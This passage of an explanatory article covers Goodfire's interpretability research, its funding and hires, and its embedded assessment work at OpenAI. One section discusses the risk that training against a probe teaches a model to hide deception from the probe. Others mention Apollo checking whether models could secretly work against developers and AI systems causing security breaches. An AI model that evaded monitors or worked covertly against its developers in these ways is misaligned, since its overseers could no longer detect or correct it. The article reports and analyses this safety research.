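| (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 6 | 15 | 3 |

Copying $n_1$ from the lower row to the upper gives 15, and copying $n_2$ leaves the answer at 6. Both are wrong, so a researcher who tested one neuron at a time would reject a correct explanation. But the two neurons together encode $S$, as half of $n_1 + n_2$. DAS searches for such combinations by training a rotation of the activation space until swapping values along some of the new axes gives the answers that the causal model predicts. Here the swap would change $S$ to 9 and leave $c$ at 3, so $n_1$ would become 12.

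If the search is flexible enough, it may find a combination that gives the right answers by accident. Tests on new inputs reduce this risk, but they can't show that the researcher chose the right causal model.

Geiger's list of *Research Highlights* includes a 2022 paper on building causal structure into networks and the DAS paper, from a 2024 conference, so his research programme is older than his job at Goodfire. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to cover interventions that transform part of a network's computation as well as ones that replace it. They also described SAEs, steering and DAS in the same terms, which makes them easier to compare.

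Geiger had also criticised sparse autoencoders, the tool on which Goodfire built its early research. ML Anthology's list of his publications, *Geiger, Atticus*, includes a 2025 paper he co-authored with the subtitle "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". The paper was about steering, the main use of Goodfire's first demo. Like the Apollo researchers, he joined Goodfire after publicly criticising its best-known method, so the company apparently did not require its recruits to believe in it.

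### Merullo: separating memory from skill

At Brown, Merullo studied what he calls computational motifs, small procedures that appear in many models and tasks. One well-known motif is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. He still lectures on motifs, but his main study at Goodfire is about memorisation. His co-authors on it included Bushnaq, from the Apollo team, who had studied related ideas in 2024.

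Language models can recite long passages from their training data. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the parameters responsible. Loss measures how badly a model predicts, and curvature describes how sharply the loss rises when the parameters change in a particular direction.

Earlier researchers had linked memorisation to high curvature, because a small change to the parameters can ruin a model's recall of a passage. Merullo and colleagues averaged over many passages, which links memorisation to low curvature instead. In an invented example with 100 passages, changing the parameters in one direction adds 0.5 to the loss on every passage. Changing them in a second direction adds 10 to the loss on one memorised passage and nothing on the rest. The average increase is 0.5 for the first direction but only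 0.1 for the one tied to memorisation.

#### The method

Measuring the curvature of a large model directly would take far too much computation, so they used an approximation called K-FAC. For each matrix $W$, they recorded the activations $a$ that enter it and the gradients $g$, which show how the loss would respond to changes in its output. The curvature is then roughly

$$F_W \approx \mathbb{E}[gg^T] \otimes \mathbb{E}[aa^T]$$

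where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words). The main directions of the two averages, $u_i$ and $v_j$, divide $W$ into simple rank-one parts. Each part has a strength of $u_i^T W v_j$, and its curvature is the product of the sizes $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ that belong to the two directions. The researchers kept the parts with the highest curvature until these made up a chosen share of the total, and set the others to zero.

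Unlike parameter decomposition, this method sorts the parts only by how widely the model uses them. That is easier to do in a large model but gives less information about what each part does.

#### Results

They edited three layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, and kept 60% of the curvature. They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, which learns to suppress particular passages, and with a simpler edit that uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to rank the parts of a matrix by size alone.

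| Measure | Unedited | Curvature | SVD | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Historical quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on other text (lower is better) | 19.04 | 22.84 | 22.49 | 23.59 |

BalancedSubnet was trained on memorised passages like those in the top row, but none of the methods had used the quotations. The curvature edit clearly generalised better than BalancedSubnet. Its advantage over SVD was small, and SVD needs no data. On a smaller, one-billion-parameter model the gap was wider, at 27.7% of quotations against 39.6%, but there BalancedSubnet harmed ordinary prediction least.

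The edited model kept some abilities and lost others. These are its scores as a share of the original model's:

| Task | Score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The most surprising result is in mathematics, where the edited model kept its plan for solving a problem but got the arithmetic wrong. In the problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model repeated the original's reasoning word for word and correctly found 20, 80 and 160, but added them up to 220 instead of 260.

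The model may have memorised sums, as people memorise multiplication tables, or it may compute them properly but with parameters that it rarely uses for anything else, which the edit would also remove. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The results for facts were similar. The model kept most of its knowledge of common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

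The researchers could run a cleaner test with images, because they could decide what the model had to memorise. They trained an image classifier with wrong labels on 10% of its pictures. After the edit, it repeated the wrong label for 3.5% of the mislabelled pictures, down from 81.6%, and gave the correct one for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new pictures also rose, from 67% to 71.7%.

The method needs no list of passages to forget, but the researchers did use known memorised text to choose which layers to edit and how much to remove. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* describes the method as "not yet mature" and sometimes heavy-handed. A developer who wanted to stop a model from reciting copyrighted books would probably not accept losing a third of its mathematics scores. The study is more useful as evidence about how models store different abilities.

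### The fellowship

By autumn 2025 the new recruits were helping Goodfire attract others. In October the company invited early- and mid-career researchers and engineers to apply for three-month fellowships. Each fellow would work full time and in person in San Francisco with a senior researcher, and finish with a paper, a product or a piece of infrastructure. Exceptional fellows could move into permanent research posts.

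Goodfire listed Merullo's work on memorisation, Geiger's on causal analysis and Lubana's on changing representations among the research directions that fellows could join. Experience in interpretability was welcome but not required, and Goodfire especially wanted good engineers who hoped to move into the field. It was therefore training new interpretability researchers as well as hiring established ones.

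The programme had started before this call. In its May advertisement, *Research Fellow* (2025), Goodfire asked for research experience in machine learning. Applicants also needed permission to work in the United States, because Goodfire did not normally sponsor visas for fellows. This must have excluded many researchers abroad, including some of the students Geiger's remote group had been set up to support.

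At least one fellow from before the October call stayed on. A neuroscientist and former Harvard postdoc began a fellowship in September 2025 and became a full-time research scientist that November, working on models used in science. Goodfire does not seem to have published a list of its fellows or said how many stayed.

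## Funding, disputes and outside interest in 2026

On 5 February 2026, Goodfire announced a $150 million Series B at a valuation of $1.25 billion, about six times its reported valuation at the Series A ten months earlier. B Capital led the round. The other investors included three earlier backers (Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and South Park Commons) and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Anthropic is not on Goodfire's list of investors, although the list ends with "and others".

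Goodfire's staff wrote in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced the round, that they had left "startups and nonprofits we founded" and put academic careers on hold. This describes Ho and Sharkey, for example.

Goodfire planned to use interpretability to control what models learn in training, which it calls intentional design, and to extract scientific knowledge from models that outperform human experts. Its main example of the second use was a model from the company Prima Mente, trained on epigenetic data, which record chemical marks that affect how genes work. Goodfire studied the inside of this model and found a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. It also promised to keep investing in basic research.

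### A different choice at DeepMind

Two months earlier, in December 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote that the team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks because progress had been disappointing. He wanted the team to work directly on safety problems and measure its success on concrete tasks.

Goodfire was still funding more ambitious research, including parameter decomposition. But McGrath shared Nanda's concern about measurement. He thought most proposed benchmarks for interpretability had no clear connection to anything that matters, and he preferred to ask whether the tools could make training produce the desired model. McGrath also thanked Nanda, among others, for comments on his essay about intentional design, so the two teams probably disagreed less than their plans suggest.

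### Intentional design

McGrath published Goodfire's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* on the day of the Series B announcement. Developers usually train a model, test it, adjust the data or the training goals, and train it again. McGrath wanted them to see what each example would teach the model and choose which parts it should learn.

His illustration is a text in which a model does simple maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at maths, but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two effects, Goodfire used an SAE to split the training signal into features. For each feature, it calculated a score, which can be written as

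$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{i,t}\,(d_i \cdot g_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, $h_{i,t}$ is the strength of feature $i$ at token $t$, and $d_i$ is the feature's direction. The gradient $g_t$ shows how the loss would change if the activation changed.

In an invented example with a single token, "maths" has the direction (1, 0) and a strength of 2, and "pirate" has the direction (0, 1) and a strength of 3. If the gradient is (−0.2, −0.1), the scores are 2 × −0.2 = −0.4 for maths and 3 × −0.1 = −0.3 for pirate. Both scores are negative, so strengthening either feature would lower the loss, and training would tend to strengthen both.

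McGrath says that simply deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails. Talking like a pirate would still lower the loss, so the model learns another way to represent it. He says other algorithms do work and names several published methods that inspired them, but he does not describe Goodfire's own in detail. He also admits there are easier ways to get rid of pirate talk, such as writing the same solutions in ordinary English.

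McGrath imagined that a language model would eventually watch another model's training and use a written constitution to decide what that model should learn from each example. Goodfire was far from that in February 2026, but its methods could shape fairly simple behaviours and rewire small circuits. McGrath said going further would require better ways to interpret gradients and parameters, and he named the Apollo team's stochastic parameter decomposition as one of the techniques Goodfire needed.

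#### The hallucination result

Goodfire's first major result was a language model that hallucinated half as often as before. The researchers used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect hallucinations. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, using the probe's output as the reward.

The probe read the activations of a copy of the model that was frozen during training. The model being trained therefore could not improve its score just by rearranging its own activations and had to write something different.

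#### The objection

Many people in AI safety worry about this kind of training. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception. The model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by learning to represent deception in a way that the probe misses. If the second is easier, the developer ends up with a model that still deceives and a probe that no longer detects it.

McGrath accepted that simple versions of the method fail for this reason, but replied that the frozen copy had held up over billions of tokens of training. More surprisingly, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own activations. He and Balsam also defended the approach in a podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. Backprop, or backpropagation, is the procedure that calculates the gradients. Their principle is to change the training problem so that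 the desired behaviour is the easy solution, rather than block a change that the training still encourages.

The hallucination result is evidence against the strongest form of the objection, that any training of this kind must ruin the probe. It is weaker evidence about deception. Researchers can check many factual claims against outside sources to see whether the probe has stopped working, but they usually have no such check on a model's hidden intentions. A model could also learn to write text that misleads even a frozen probe.

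A second objection is that developers may need interpretability for a final, independent test of a model before release, and the test may mean little if they have already used interpretability in training. McGrath suggested using different tools for each. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as SAEs and parameter decomposition, while a test before release can use slower and more thorough ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals. He conceded that tools with the same assumptions may miss the same problems. He also called all such solutions hypothetical and said they would need extensive testing before use on a frontier model.

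Some critics also feared that interpretability would help AI systems improve themselves. McGrath wrote that Goodfire was not trying to do this and did not need to build a general superintelligence. That is hard to reconcile with the company's 2025 mission of designing superintelligent AI, unless the mission referred to narrow scientific models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

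By September 2026, Goodfire was also tracing problems back to training data, using data and software published by Ai2, a research institute that makes open language models. According to Ai2, Goodfire used them to predict how training would change a model, find the individual examples behind unwanted behaviour and test fixes. The first objection is weaker when the fix is to change the data, because the model gets no reward for evading a probe.

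### Cammarata's essay on neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had joined Goodfire by spring 2025, challenged the main reason for using SAEs, which was that single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that most neurons can be understood without such tools, and that he and others had misread the early evidence for superposition.

Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Cammarata and Chris Olah had studied at OpenAI. One famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. He and Olah had also found a circuit in which the network seemed to spread its "car" feature over several dog neurons and recover it later. When Cammarata looked again, he found that nothing in the network recovered the feature.

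He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions used neurons for broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated concepts as superposition would predict.

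Cammarata explains most of the remaining confusing neurons with what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's function grows in small, related steps. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron had two unrelated functions.

For language models, Cammarata gave rough estimates from Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. He counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each a "pole". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in a different model. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure progress, because they come from different tools and standards.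 Cammarata called the essay a working hypothesis and warned that the exact percentages depend on what counts as one job.

#### The companion study

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata and McGrath, reported more precise results in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) on 10 November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks (experts).

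For each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so the model depends mostly on a small share of strong activations. They also found that most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the rest, although some really do have several.

AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. The researchers tested these descriptions in three ways:

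- A second model used a description to judge whether a neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is a fairly easy comparison.
- The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired.
- A model used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons respond more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

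The last test is especially useful because a vague description would be unlikely to pass it.

#### Criticism and later tests

The essay drew a lot of praise and some sharp criticism before the companion study came out. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's report on the reaction. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the outlook for interpretability much.

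Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said he had not found a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

The companion study partly answers Potts because it tests the idea directly. It does much less to answer Hilton, because someone can know what each neuron does without knowing how thousands of them produce an answer. In the Apollo team's much smaller language model, explaining the single word "her" took 150 subcomponents, and the explanation was still imperfect.

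Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, soon tested parts of the claim and supported it in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

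*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported less favourable results. The group measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. Larger models may therefore have tidier neurons and still be harder to understand as a whole.

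The results could also depend on the choice of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked what material Goodfire had used and suggested trying gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. Safety researchers care most about unusual situations like these, so good results on ordinary text would not be enough.

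### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

In summer 2026, OpenAI's AI systems caused security breaches inside and outside the company. While staff tried to work out why, chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published in November. The reported acquisition price was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation.

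The Information reported the same day, in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. The talks covered a possible partnership as well as a purchase.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), citing The Information's report, writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. A sale would have risked the independence that Ho had described as a reason to join. It would also have given OpenAI a company that its rival Anthropic had helped fund.

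#### The embedded assessment

Goodfire did agree to work inside OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. In an embedded assessment, outside researchers examine an AI company's models and systems from inside the company. METR and Transluce are both research organisations that test AI systems. The four have different tasks:

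| Organisation | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Goodfire | Monitor, debug and help align training runs by studying the models' internals |
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test its monitoring |
| Transluce | Check how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations work |

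Apollo and Goodfire, which had hired Apollo's former interpretability researchers, were therefore both working at OpenAI less than two years after Apollo chose to focus on evals.

OpenAI said it would give assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the task. These include versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data and conversations with staff. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI did not say which of these Goodfire would get.

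Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make their models safer, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", but was glad that OpenAI was getting the help. His description seems fair. An organisation that helps to fix a training run is also less independent when it judges the result, much like a tool used for both training and testing.

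The published limits are clearest for Apollo. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited their work. Under further terms quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Those terms also let Apollo publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Goodfire's terms may be different, since arrangements with OpenAI vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of only six weeks.

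Critics mostly objected that OpenAI was giving less access than Altman had promised. In September he had said that independent evaluators would have access similar to employees'. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list.

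OpenAI answered that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request official statements about things they have learned informally.
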